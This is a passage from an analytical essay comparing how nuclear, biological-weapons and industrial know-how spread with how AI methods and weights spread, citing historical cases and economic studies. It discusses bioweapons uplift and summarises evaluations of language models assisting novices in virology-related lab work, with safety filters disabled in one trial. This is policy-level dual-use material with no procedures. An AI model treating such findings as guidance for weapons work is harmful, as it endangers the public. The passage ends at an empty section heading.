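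The fullest account comes from the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that published newly declassified documents on the project. David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates, started that spring. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. They could use the laboratory's computers but not its classified information, and they communicated with their supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody's facial expression could reveal anything. Livermore had planned for the project to take one year. The physicists worked on it part-time for about three years, for a total of about three person-years.

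The physicists finished with a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. Livermore's experts judged that the bomb would have worked, with a yield of the same order as that of the Hiroshima bomb. Two reviewers complained that the physicists had chosen a scientifically interesting problem when a real government would have wanted quick results, which suggests that a bomb could have been designed in less than three person-years.

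This is strong evidence that secrecy about the design was a weak barrier even in the 1960s, because two or three newcomers with a library had done what many people thought required secret knowledge. But James Frank, the Livermore designer who edited the project's report, said they ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and doubted that just any three physicists would have managed it.

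The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment also did not build the bomb they designed. They did not have to make or obtain any material, find out whether workers could manufacture the parts, or fix whatever went wrong. Those stages had swelled the staff at Los Alamos and occupied the British for years. The experiment and the case studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. Good physicists could complete a design on paper, but turning one into a working device took a large organization. Frank himself said that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts but passing on understanding was much harder.

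### Material or know-how?

Many experts think the main obstacle to building nuclear weapons is obtaining fissile material (enriched uranium or plutonium), rather than the design or the skill. The National Security Archive calls access to this material the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. During World War II, building the American plutonium reactors at Hanford took as many as 45,000 workers, 15 times the technical staff of Los Alamos. MacKenzie and Spinardi agreed that control of fissile material had been the most prominent barrier so far.

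A leaked or published method shortens a project only if it speeds up the task that is delaying it. Suppose a country needs three years to design a nuclear weapon and five to make the fissile material, and does both at once. A leaked design that cuts the design work to one year saves no time, because the country still has to wait five years for the material. If it could buy the material, the same leak would save two years. Documents may therefore have seemed of little use to some programs because another task was delaying them.

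A government that knows it will wait years for fissile material has time to train its designers, so a shortage of skill may never show up in the dates of its weapons program. MacKenzie and Spinardi worried about such material becoming available illegally, since nobody is known to have tried to build a bomb starting with it. They thought an attempt would still run into serious practical problems, but they could not rule out a simpler route that required less skill.

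### A "show slower"

Dennis agrees with much of MacKenzie and Spinardi's history but draws a more modest conclusion. In his view, a lack of tacit knowledge is a "show slower" that delays a determined country without stopping it. The country's weapons program fails more often at the beginning, costs more and takes longer. That delay is valuable to a government trying to prevent the spread of weapons because it gives diplomacy or economic pressure time to work. In the terms used earlier, Dennis expects friction and lag, but not permanent exclusion.

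He also points out that the need for skill can fade. When biologists first began using PCR, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands". Companies later sold machines that did the work, so new users only had to learn to operate them. Collins also found that people gradually discover which details matter and build them into ready-made equipment. A delay that depends on unwritten skill should therefore shrink as more groups succeed.

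Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, treats tacit knowledge as something that organizations exchange and rebuild, not only as something a few experts know. That fits the British case, where 20 veterans knew a great deal but still needed a large staff to work out the rest. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, likewise describes a weapons complex as a system of materials, skills and institutions, whose tacit knowledge erodes as the system breaks down.

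If Sims is right, a government that loses its experts can train replacements as long as the organization survives, and a rival who hires away one or two people gets only part of what they could do in their old jobs. Keeping a whole experienced team from moving would then do more to slow a rival than keeping any one person.

### What carries over to AI

The laser builders left things out of their papers because of rivalry and because they didn't know which details mattered. Both reasons apply to AI developers too, since neither depends on whether the product is a physical object.

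But many of the other delays did come from physical objects. One British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to run and gave up. Software is much easier to copy, because a training program that works in one place will generally work elsewhere on suitable hardware, apart from small numerical differences. A rival who receives the code therefore mostly avoids this kind of failure.

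The difference is even greater for weights, because anyone who has a model's weights can make a thousand copies of them, whereas a country that acquired one finished bomb could not copy it that way. The nuclear cases are therefore evidence about how long it takes to rebuild a capability from documents, but not about how fast it spreads once others have the weights.

Feedback is usually much faster in AI as well. A programmer can find out in seconds that a program crashes and in hours whether an idea helps a small model. Weapon designers had few tests, and sometimes didn't know why a prediction had come out right. The largest training runs are more like the weapons tests, because they can take weeks and cost millions of dollars, and a disappointing result may have many causes. The nuclear record is probably a better guide to those runs than to ordinary machine learning research, where a determined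 reader can keep trying.

Expertise is also harder to contain in AI than it was in nuclear weapons. The United States had at most about 80 experienced nuclear weapon designers, and governments tried to stop such people from helping other countries. An AI engineer can often go to work for a competitor, which may already have staff who have trained similar models. Even materials are less of a bottleneck in AI, because companies can rent compute by the hour, whereas countries could not rent plutonium.

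Announcing a result can also encourage rivals, even if the developer withholds everything else. Britain's 1952 test helped convince the French that a bomb was within their reach, although Britain had given them no design. Two years later, they committed to building one.

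## Biology: case studies and a test with novices

In nuclear weapons programs, a long wait for fissile material can hide a shortage of skill. Such a shortage is easier to see in biological weapons programs, because the equipment has ordinary uses in medicine and industry and companies sell it openly. If equipment and published science were enough, many programs should have succeeded. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefense researcher at George Mason University, counts only two that did, the American and the Soviet, and thinks even their success was limited. She and a colleague interviewed scientists, technicians and managers from both programs, and she describes their findings in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*. Her count covers only known programs, and a treaty and a strong taboo may have kept many countries from trying.

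### Two large weapons programs and two small ones

The American program ran for almost three decades, until 1969. It drew scientists from universities such as Harvard and MIT and built facilities for research, production and testing. Veterans told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that it took them about two decades to feel they knew enough about the agents to use them as weapons. The program never produced a weapon that suited the military's needs, according to a set of reviews of her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016, *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*). Ouagrham-Gormley blames divided management, poor coordination, repeated reorganizations and the low priority that leaders gave the work.

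The Soviet program had more money, staff and facilities, and it continued in secret until the early 1990s, although the country had signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. It produced agents by the ton, but individual projects were slow. In the 1970s the government opened a new facility and hired leading virologists from the local university. They needed about five years to learn weapons work, even though experienced weapons scientists from another facility trained them.

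The most informative case about documents is the transfer of an anthrax weapon from the Russian institute that designed it to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The factory received extensive instructions and samples, but its staff couldn't make the weapon until a team of the designers came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the new site took three more years. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, the whole transfer took five years and the result differed from the original. Both sites were in the Soviet Union and nobody was withholding anything, so a rival with only the documents would presumably have done worse. But much of the delay came from local conditions, which matter far less in software.

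Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes the Soviet program's problems to rigid central planning, shortages, political interference and secrecy. Staff concentrated on following the "correct" procedures and sometimes faked results. Secrecy is especially harmful because a scientist who is stuck may not know that somebody elsewhere in the program has already solved the problem, or even that this person exists. In an earlier article, *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), she argued that covert programs suffer most from this isolation.

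Iraq's program began with some competent scientists, though they weren't specialists in the agents it chose. The government then replaced many of them with people it considered loyal. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, started with almost no relevant expertise. It lost some of what it had learned when it moved its work from Tokyo to the Mount Fuji area to avoid attention. Neither program came close to its goals.

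Jacques Hymans, a political scientist and one of the reviewers, admired the book but noted that it never defines success. A program can fail to make a weapon that an army would want and still be capable of killing many people. He gave the example of an accidental release from a Soviet facility in 1979, which might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had blown the other way. He also asked how the Soviet program achieved anything if its management was as bad as Iraq's. Perhaps it was so large and fragmented that its scientists could escape political control. The histories are therefore good evidence that money and documents did not bring quick results, but weaker evidence about which organizational fault caused the delay.

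### What published experiments leave out

Civilian research gives a closer view of what a published paper leaves out. In 2002, scientists at Stony Brook University made poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, raising fears that terrorists could make other viruses the same way. Kathleen Vogel, a biochemist and social scientist, later studied how the group worked. *Could Terrorists Exploit Synthetic Biology?* (Tucker, 2011) recounts her finding that they relied heavily on skills acquired over years. One step depended on small tricks and sensory cues, and the experiment failed if somebody did it badly.

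The Stony Brook group tried to keep its routines, materials and technicians the same because it couldn't always tell which differences mattered. A visiting researcher from Belgium learned the difficult step there but couldn't repeat it in his home laboratory. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says in one account that the visitor's stay lasted about a year and in another that it lasted six years, but either is far more training than a reader of the paper would get.

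*Restricted science* (2014), which she wrote with Shannon Fye, also compares a paper from the J. Craig Venter Institute, an American genetics laboratory, with interviews of the people who did the work. The 2010 paper described a bacterial cell with a synthetic genome and spent two sentences on problems with one stage. In the interviews, Fye learned that this stage had failed routinely for two years and that the scientist responsible had asked to move to another project. When a colleague once worked beside that scientist with the same supplies and tried to copy what she did, he got 20 successes to her 2,000.

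Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye also cite the drug company Amgen, which failed to reproduce 89 percent of the findings from 53 major cancer papers. That figure is less useful here because a replication can fail even with good instructions if the original result was wrong. The Stony Brook and Venter experiments avoid this problem because both groups had clearly succeeded. But both experiments were barely possible for anyone at the time, and missing know-how matters most in work that difficult.

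Vogel doesn't think terrorists can readily exploit synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms from designed DNA, according to NC State's *The Devil's in the Details*. But she also thinks security experts know too little about what happens in laboratories to assess the risk well.

### When officials tried to withhold the method

In late 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions of two studies of H5N1 bird flu but remove the details that would let others repeat the experiments. This was nearly the opposite of a methods-only release. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known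 to have caught it. The board had never made such a recommendation before, and *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out that it had no legal power to enforce one.

The journals' editors agreed to consider this, but only if flu researchers and health officials around the world could still get the full details. The US government began looking for a way to share them with approved people. In February 2012, after a meeting at the World Health Organization, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries signed a letter calling for full publication.

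The board met again at the end of March to consider revised papers and reversed itself. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), its members unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 to publish the data and methods in Fouchier's after some revisions. The majority now believed neither paper would enable misuse in the near term. They also thought the findings could help countries watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses, and that withholding them would damage international cooperation. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper was "immediately and directly enabling" and doubted that health agencies could make much use of the data soon.

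A further, practical reason was that officials still hadn't found a secure way to share the details selectively, as they told the board at the March meeting. Ken Berns, a board member, later said that "they couldn't make redaction work" because no agency would take on the job, according to *One Study, Two Paths*. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's later that year. Because both papers were published, the dispute doesn't show whether withholding the methods would have slowed anyone down.

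AI developers can give approved people hosted access to a model, an option the board lacked. Nobody can share a written method that way, because anyone who reads the missing pages can remember them or pass them on.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye thought the board had assessed the danger poorly when it made its first recommendation. It had interviewed the lead authors and several flu experts, but not the scientists and technicians who had done the laboratory work and knew how hard it was to repeat. One of the two studies had taken ten years to prepare and four to carry out, though somebody who already knew the work could be done would probably need less time.

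The board later gave more weight to skill. NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012) lists four features of a study that might justify restricting how scientists communicate it. One is that someone could misuse it with little further information and only readily accessible expertise, technology and materials.

### Buying what used to take skill

Some people expect "deskilling", a gradual fall in the hands-on skill that a technique requires. Their central claim is that expertise can become more accessible without anybody publishing more. Tucker cites several genetic-engineering methods that only specialists could once use, but that undergraduates and even some advanced high school students can use now. Companies turned parts of the work into kits, machines and mail-order services. Christopher Chyba of Princeton and Gerald Epstein, a science policy researcher,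 expected the same to happen to whole-genome synthesis.

Synthetic biologists wanted to build organisms from standard parts that anyone could combine. In *What rough beast?*, Mukunda, Oye and Mohr called this effort "a sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge in bioengineering". They thought its success would remove one of the main obstacles to biological weapons.

In this respect a kit is more like a model's weights than a paper. If deskilling works this way, the capability spreads through the product for sale, and a published method matters mostly because it helps a company develop that product.

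Skeptics reply that deskilling usually makes only some stages of a project easier. When Tucker wrote in 2011, companies could supply pieces of DNA, but the later stages were still difficult, and a project moves only as fast as its hardest remaining stage. Many of the standard parts also behaved unpredictably when people combined them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that kits and machines create new problems, which a beginner may not recognize. Tucker also cites earlier promises that failed. The historian Helen Anne Curry found that between 1925 and 1955, promoters of new plant-breeding methods said amateur gardeners would soon be using them. The methods produced new roses and orchids, but amateurs never adopted them.

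Past failures don't show that future attempts will fail. *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*, written by an anonymous reader of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's history, finds the history valuable but disagrees with her opposition to publication restrictions and her confidence that new technology won't greatly lower the barriers.

### The argument that the barrier is overstated

Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey apply a similar argument to AI in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), a paper for the research organization RAND. They say that safety assessments have created a false sense of security by relying on the need for tacit knowledge as a barrier to making biological weapons.

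They first look at people who succeeded without the expected training, mainly a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemistry to make an explosive. They also examine past efforts to write down how scientists produce viruses. From these cases they draw a list of "elements of success" for technical projects, all of which a language model can put into words. They then question three models from 2024 about a test task in virology and judge that all three gave accurate guidance. They conclude that existing models could already guide a motivated person. One of the three, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, was an open-weight model, so no company could withdraw it.

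Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that arguments of this kind define tacit knowledge too narrowly, as tips that nobody has yet written down. That is close to what Harry Collins called relational tacit knowledge, and she accepts that people can put some of it into words. But she says that other skills are unconscious, and that some knowledge belongs to a team and disappears when the team breaks up. She also argues that a beginner can't tell good advice from bad, and that making an agent is only the first of many stages in making a weapon.

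The Norwegian case shows that a determined individual can learn more alone than experts might expect. But it is one success, and the people who tried and failed are mostly unknown. Living organisms are also less predictable than chemicals. The models gave two experts accurate answers, but this doesn't show what a beginner could do with the models, because experts know what to ask and can recognize a mistake. Finding out requires a laboratory experiment with beginners.

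### A randomized trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran such an experiment in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. They recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to language models and the internet, and the other 76 to have the internet alone. The companies' safety filters were switched off, so refusals were less likely to hide what the models could do.

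The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks, including measuring liquids accurately, growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless laboratory virus. The staff told them the goals but not how to reach them. Participants could try as often as they liked. The assessors didn't know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three central tasks, which was the main outcome, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are thus compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

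The interval is wide because hardly anyone finished. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rate they saw without AI, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial can rule out a very large benefit from these models for these beginners, but not a moderate one.

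The secondary results mostly favored AI:

| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, those who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |
| Completed all three central tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The difference in the first row narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, while the one in the second row met it. People with AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 stages, and the AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of them. They also combined the tasks in one analysis and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They designed that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

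The results across tasks don't fully fit either side of the debate. More than half of the participants without AI taught themselves to grow cells, a task that was supposed to depend on skills people learn from a mentor. This supports Brent and McKelvey's suspicion that experts exaggerate the need for an apprenticeship. Assembling DNA required more computer analysis, and for that task the models often gave wrong answers that beginners failed to catch, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would have predicted.

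The trial also made the work easier than it would be outside the trial. The organizers had set up the laboratory and obtained the supplies, and the participants practiced separate tasks instead of carrying out one project from start to finish. Participants who succeeded at these tasks therefore might not have been able to complete a whole project on their own.

### What AI can add to a paper

The models in the trial, such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because both models and users were improving. They also noted that leading models already outperformed experts on written tests of biological troubleshooting. Such models can supply some of what a paper omits, such as why a procedure commonly fails and what to check first.

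Novices don't always get the full benefit of AI. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on biology problems entirely on computers. Those with AI did better than those without it, but on many tests they did worse than the models alone. Some probably overruled correct advice. AI made them more likely to correct major errors, by an estimated 37 percentage points (confidence interval 6 to 67), which is evidence that novices with AI can catch serious mistakes.

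Physical work adds two further difficulties. Beginners need practice even with a perfect explanation, and a model can respond only to what they tell or show it. They may not realize that a detail is worth mentioning, and 40 percent of the AI group in the laboratory trial never uploaded a picture. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show how to do something with one's hands.

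AI can therefore already supply much of the know-how that authors could have written down but didn't. It is less able to supply physical skill or to find the cause when a result depends on something nobody has measured. The second limit will weaken if machines do more of the handling. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an industry brief, describes specialized AI tools as parts of increasingly automated laboratory work. Machine learning research has much less of this problem because an AI agent can write code, run it and read the error messages itself.

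Better AI help also changes the effect of papers already public. When the biosecurity board considered the H5N1 studies in 2012, it asked what readers could do with them in the near term. But a paper that few people could use when it was published may become usable later, as AI fills in more of what it leaves out, and by then nobody can withdraw it.

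## Industry: what copying costs and how long it takes

Histories of weapons programs give dates and staff numbers but few costs. Since the 1970s, economists have studied how technology spreads in ordinary manufacturing, using samples of dozens or hundreds of companies. They have measured how much it costs to teach a technology to a partner, how much it costs a competitor to copy it, and how soon competitors find out about it.

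### What it costs to teach a willing partner

In *Technology transfer by multinational firms*, Teece (1977) measured the resources companies used to move a manufacturing technology from a plant in one country to a plant in another. He studied 26 projects in which companies were helping their own affiliates or partners. He was testing an assumption many economists used to hold, that technical knowledge cost almost nothing to pass on once it existed.

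Teece counted the cost of conveying and absorbing know-how, such as manufacturing procedures, quality control and ways of organizing the work, but not the cost of machinery, blueprints or technical specifications. *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving* (von Hippel, 1994) reports that transferring this know-how accounted for an average of 19 percent of a project's total cost, with a range of 2 to 59 percent.

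Nobody in these projects was trying to withhold anything, but a rival who has only a published method must recover similar know-how without a teacher and would usually have to spend more. Teece's figure also includes the cost of teaching people things that the owner could have written down, so it doesn't measure tacit knowledge alone.

The cost of transferring a technology was highest the first time a company did it and fell with experience, according to *Towards a revised framework*, a United Nations University review of research on technology transfer. It was also higher for complex technologies and for recipients far behind the supplier.

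The same review describes how suppliers responded when India limited how much its companies could pay for foreign technology. They sent existing drawings and specifications, which were the cheapest to provide, and held back their engineers' time, which was expensive. One supplier said the Indian company had received "not 'know how' let alone 'know why'". In a study of British companies' agreements with Indian ones, suppliers thought that 40 percent of the recipients had failed to absorb the know-how on offer. Suppliers have a reason to blame their customers, but one recipient also admitted having underestimated how much specialized knowledge the work required.

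### What it costs to copy a competitor

In a 1981 study with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner, Edwin Mansfield, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, measured what competitors paid to copy products without being taught how. The three researchers collected data on 48 new products from companies in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries.

In the study Mansfield (1984) describes in *R&D and Innovation*, imitators spent on average about 65 percent as much as the innovator and took about 70 percent as long. The cost of imitation covered everything from applied research to prototypes, factory equipment and the start of manufacturing and marketing, as well as the work of legally getting around any patent on the original product. The time ran from the start of the imitator's research to the day its product went on sale.

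Cost ratios varied widely around these averages. In the original 1981 article, about half of the products had a ratio below 40 percent or above 90 percent. In about one case in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing. Mansfield and his coauthors attributed this to the innovator's experience with related products, which had given it know-how that its patents didn't disclose. Part of the remaining variation depended on research's share of the innovator's budget, because an imitator can skip research when it already knows the answer but still has to pay for its own factory.

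The imitators in this study could often buy the product and take it apart, which readers of an AI paper may not be able to do. But they seldom had a detailed account of how the innovator had made it. The study therefore measures copying from a mixture of sources and can't show how much time or money a published method would have saved.

Patents did little to stop imitation. For 23 of the 33 products with usable data, companies estimated that the patent had raised the cost of imitation by less than 20 percent, although for six it had at least doubled the cost. Competitors imitated about 60 percent of the patented products within four years. Industries where imitation was cheap and easy also tended to have more evenly divided markets. The cost of copying may therefore affect how many companies get a technology as well as how soon, though a correlation across industries can't prove that.

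### How soon competitors find out

In 1985 Mansfield published a survey of 100 American companies about how quickly their information leaked. On average, competitors knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They had detailed information about what the product or process was and how it worked within about a year of its development. Competitors learned from suppliers, customers, patents, employees who changed jobs and conversations among engineers, and by taking products apart.

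These figures are companies' own estimates, and a company may not know what its competitors know. They also describe when competitors had the information, and competitors may not have been able to use it until much later. But if AI methods leaked at the same speed, publishing a method at launch would let competitors learn of it about a year sooner at most.

*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, a later study, used citations to measure how quickly published science spread. The most common delay before scientists at one company cited another company's work was 3.3 years, compared with 4.8 years for technology at the same companies. University research spread slightly faster than company science, in about three years. These delays are much longer than those in Mansfield's survey because people citing the work must first finish and publish their own. But the difference between science and technology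 suggests that knowledge in scientific papers spreads faster than other technical knowledge from the same companies.

### How companies protect what they know

*Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987, reprinted 2013) describes the first large survey of how companies protect inventions, usually called the Yale survey. Levin and colleagues asked roughly 650 research executives in 130 lines of business to rate several methods from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh ran a similar survey at Carnegie Mellon University in 1994, with responses from 1,478 American industrial laboratories. They instead asked what percentage of a laboratory's innovations each method had effectively protected.

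| Method of protection | Yale, products (1–7) | Yale, processes (1–7) | Carnegie Mellon, products | Carnegie Mellon, processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 5.4 | 5.1 | 53% | 38% |
| Secrecy | 3.6 | 4.3 | 51% | 51% |
| Patents | 4.3 | 3.5 | 35% | 23% |

Lead time means being first to market and profiting before competitors catch up. Its high scores suggest that companies expected competitors to copy them and relied on the delay. The Yale executives thought secrecy worked better for manufacturing processes than for products, which makes sense because customers see the product but not the factory. In the Carnegie Mellon survey, secrecy scored almost as high as lead time for products and higher for processes. The two surveys asked different questions, so the difference in their results doesn't prove that secrecy had become more effective. Both also measured managers' opinions rather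 than actual delays.

A patent is a kind of methods-only release, because the law requires the inventor to describe the invention in exchange for a temporary right to stop others from using it. Many laboratories in the Carnegie Mellon survey said they had decided against a patent because it would disclose too much or because competitors could easily invent around it. However, Levin and colleagues point out that public disclosure doesn't always spread an invention. The executives they surveyed rated independent research highest as a way to learn about competitors' technology, and rated publications and technical meetings about the same as hiring a competitor's researchers.

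Companies' plans for foreign markets also showed that they considered processes harder to protect abroad. In 1974, Mansfield asked seven large American chemical companies how they expected to use new technologies abroad during the first five years. They expected to rely on exports in 83 percent of cases for entirely new processes, but in only 4 percent for entirely new products, which they mostly planned to manufacture abroad. In his wider research, companies said they could hardly tell whether a foreign company was illegally copying a process. Exporting the finished goods let them sell what the process made while keeping the process in their own factories. An AI developer does much the same by offering hosted access but keeping the weights. The comparison doesn't hold for distillation, since a chemical company's customers can't usually reconstruct a process by buying enough of the chemical.

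### Which parts of a recipe travel badly

Von Hippel, who studies innovation at MIT, defines the "stickiness" of a piece of information as the extra cost of getting it to a particular place in a form that a particular person can use. Stickiness therefore depends on the recipient as well as the information. A page of equations may cost almost nothing to pass to a specialist but a lot to pass to someone who must first learn the mathematics. The owner can also make information stickier by charging for it or withholding it.

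Tacit skill is one reason information can be sticky, or hard to transfer. Information that people could write down in full can also be sticky, sometimes because there is too much of it and nobody knows which part will matter. Von Hippel quotes a scientist on the difficulty of copying a gravitational-wave detector. The original builder might forget to mention that a technician always puts a physics journal on top of some parts while the glue dries, and the journal's weight might turn out to be essential.

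Marcie Tyre and von Hippel found the same difficulty in factories. They traced 27 failures of machines that assembled circuit boards. The engineers who had designed the machines worked in a laboratory two or three hours' drive away. The work of diagnosing a problem moved between the factory and the laboratory about twice on average, and seven times in the most difficult case. The engineers had to visit because they couldn't tell which facts they needed until they had started working on the problem, even though no single fact was very hard to send to the laboratory.

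From this we can predict which parts of an AI method will be hard to transfer. Von Hippel cites the economist Richard Nelson's distinction between general knowledge, which professionals in a field can share easily, and specific designs and practices, which are harder to learn. The idea for a new architecture is general, so a few equations may be enough to convey it to an experienced reader. The practices that keep a particular cluster of chips running, or that catch errors in a particular dataset, are much more specific. A rival with different chips and data might not want those details, and would have to learn the equivalent ones for its own system, which no paper could have contained.

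People can also pay to make information less sticky. Bessen argues in *The Two Faces of Innovation* that they do this by writing knowledge down, agreeing on standards or building the knowledge into equipment. These steps cost money upfront, so they are worthwhile only if enough people will use the result. People therefore tend to learn a new technology through expensive personal instruction, and the cost of learning it falls later. His examples include an automatic loom introduced in 1895, which reduced what weavers had to know and spread among new mills in the American South, where few workers had textile experience.

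If AI follows this pattern, withholding code should delay others most when a technique is new and few people use it. As more people adopt the technique, other developers have more reason to write and share a good version. Others then have less need for the original developer's code, even if it is never released.

### Spinning machines, a bomber and a stealth fighter

Britain once tried to keep its textile industry's workers and machines from leaving the country. A 1719 law restricted recruiting skilled workers to go abroad, and a 1774 law banned exporting tools and machines for making cotton and linen. Parliament ended the restrictions on workers in 1824 and on machinery in 1843.

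Samuel Slater got around the controls by quietly leaving Britain in 1789. He had worked for years in a Derbyshire mill run by a former partner of Richard Arkwright, the inventor of a water-powered spinning machine. Slater took no drawings to the United States. A Rhode Island firm had already bought spinning machines that American mechanics had built on Arkwright's principles, but it couldn't get them to work well enough. With help from local craftsmen, Slater built new ones and had them spinning by water power in December 1790, about a year after he joined the firm.

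That was 19 years after Arkwright opened his first water-powered mill, but the laws don't explain all of the delay. The American Revolution interrupted trade, and American businesses had less money and smaller markets. A German merchant had opened a mill using Arkwright's methods near Düsseldorf by 1784. Slater's success after others had failed suggests that the Rhode Island firm needed an experienced person more than another machine.

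The Soviet copy of the American B-29 bomber shows how much work can remain for someone who has an artifact but not the method used to make it. Three intact B-29s made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East in 1944 after attacking Japanese targets, and the Soviet Union kept them. In June 1945 Joseph Stalin ordered the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the bomber. Tupolev's engineers took one apart, used another for test flights and training, and kept the third for reference.

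Even with a complete B-29 to copy, Soviet engineers had to work out what each part was made of and how a Soviet factory could produce it. American engineers had specified sheet metal in fractions of an inch, but Soviet mills used millimeters, so the Soviet engineers had to choose substitutes without making the aircraft too heavy. They also installed Soviet engines instead of copying the American ones. The copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947, 23 months after Stalin's order. Boeing took about 25 months to get from the August 1940 order for the first B-29 prototypes to the first flight.

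Copying thus took about 90 percent as long as designing the original. The comparison is rough, because Boeing was working during a wartime expansion and the Soviet Union was recovering from an invasion. Unlike somebody with a model's weights, the Soviet engineers couldn't simply duplicate what they had.

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, who study military technology, argue that such copying has become much harder. Their 2019 article *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* compares Germany's response to the British battleship *Dreadnought* with China's attempt to match the American F-22 stealth fighter. Germany had a comparable battleship in service less than three years after *Dreadnought* joined the British navy in 1906. China had espionage, foreign technology and a huge industrial economy to draw on, but its J-20 entered service in 2017, almost 12 years after the F-22, and Gilli and Gilli judged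 it still inferior, especially in its engines.

Gilli and Gilli's explanation is complexity. A modern fighter has hundreds of thousands of parts and millions of lines of software, and a small change in one part can cause problems in many others. Engineers learn to handle these interactions by building and testing similar systems. In the early twentieth century, a country with strong civilian shipyards and steelworks already had much of what it needed to build a battleship, but Gilli and Gilli think the skills needed for a stealth fighter are too specialized to pick up from civilian industry.

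Two cases can't establish a general trend, and being 12 years late with an inferior fighter may not matter much if China can counter the F-22 in other ways. Applied to AI, their argument implies that a rival's existing experience matters more than its access to secrets. Training a leading model, like building a fighter, requires many parts to work together, but civilian companies already do this work and many of the tools are public. An established AI company is therefore more like Germany in 1906 than like China trying to build a stealth fighter, though a government starting without experienced people could face many of China's difficulties.

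### A $100 million project

If a company spends two years and $100 million developing a new product, a competitor would spend $65 million and 16.8 months copying it, at Mansfield's average ratios. How far behind the competitor finishes depends on when it starts copying.

| When the competitor starts | Finishes after the innovator by |
|---|---|
| 12 months into the project, on hearing of it | 4.8 months |
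| 18 months into the project, on hearing of it | 10.8 months |
| At launch, with a published method | 16.8 months |
| A year after launch, when the details leak | 28.8 months |

Publishing the method at launch would save 12 months for a competitor that would otherwise wait for the details to leak. It would save less time for one that began as soon as it heard of the project, since that competitor might already have solved many of the problems. But a competitor that starts early has less to copy, so its work might take longer than 16.8 months. The cost is just as uncertain. It would be $40 million at a ratio of 40 percent and $90 million at 90 percent, and about half of Mansfield's cases fell outside that range.

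The average ratio may not apply to AI, because AI developers spend their money differently. If, for example, $70 million of the $100 million went on experiments and failed training runs and $30 million on the final run, a thorough paper might let a competitor skip most of the experiments and spend little more than $30 million. With a vague paper, the competitor might have to repeat most of them and spend almost as much as the original developer. Mansfield's companies also had to pay for factories and marketing, whereas an AI developer can rent chips and may not want to sell anything.

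Waiting also makes AI cheaper to copy in a way that had no close equivalent in Mansfield's industries. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given result halved every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continues, a $30 million run would cost about $7.5 million 16 months later at the same price for compute. The competitor would save that money even if the original developer had published nothing, as long as somebody else's improvements were available. It might also save time by hiring the developer's staff or distilling the model through hosted access.

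## Experiments in reproducing machine learning papers

The $100 million example doesn't show how much work a good paper saves a competitor. Machine learning researchers have tested this by trying to reproduce published results, sometimes with the original code and sometimes without it. Almost all the systems they rebuilt were far smaller than a leading language model, so these experiments show how hard it is to turn a description into working software but don't account for the cost of a huge training run.

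### Working without the authors' code

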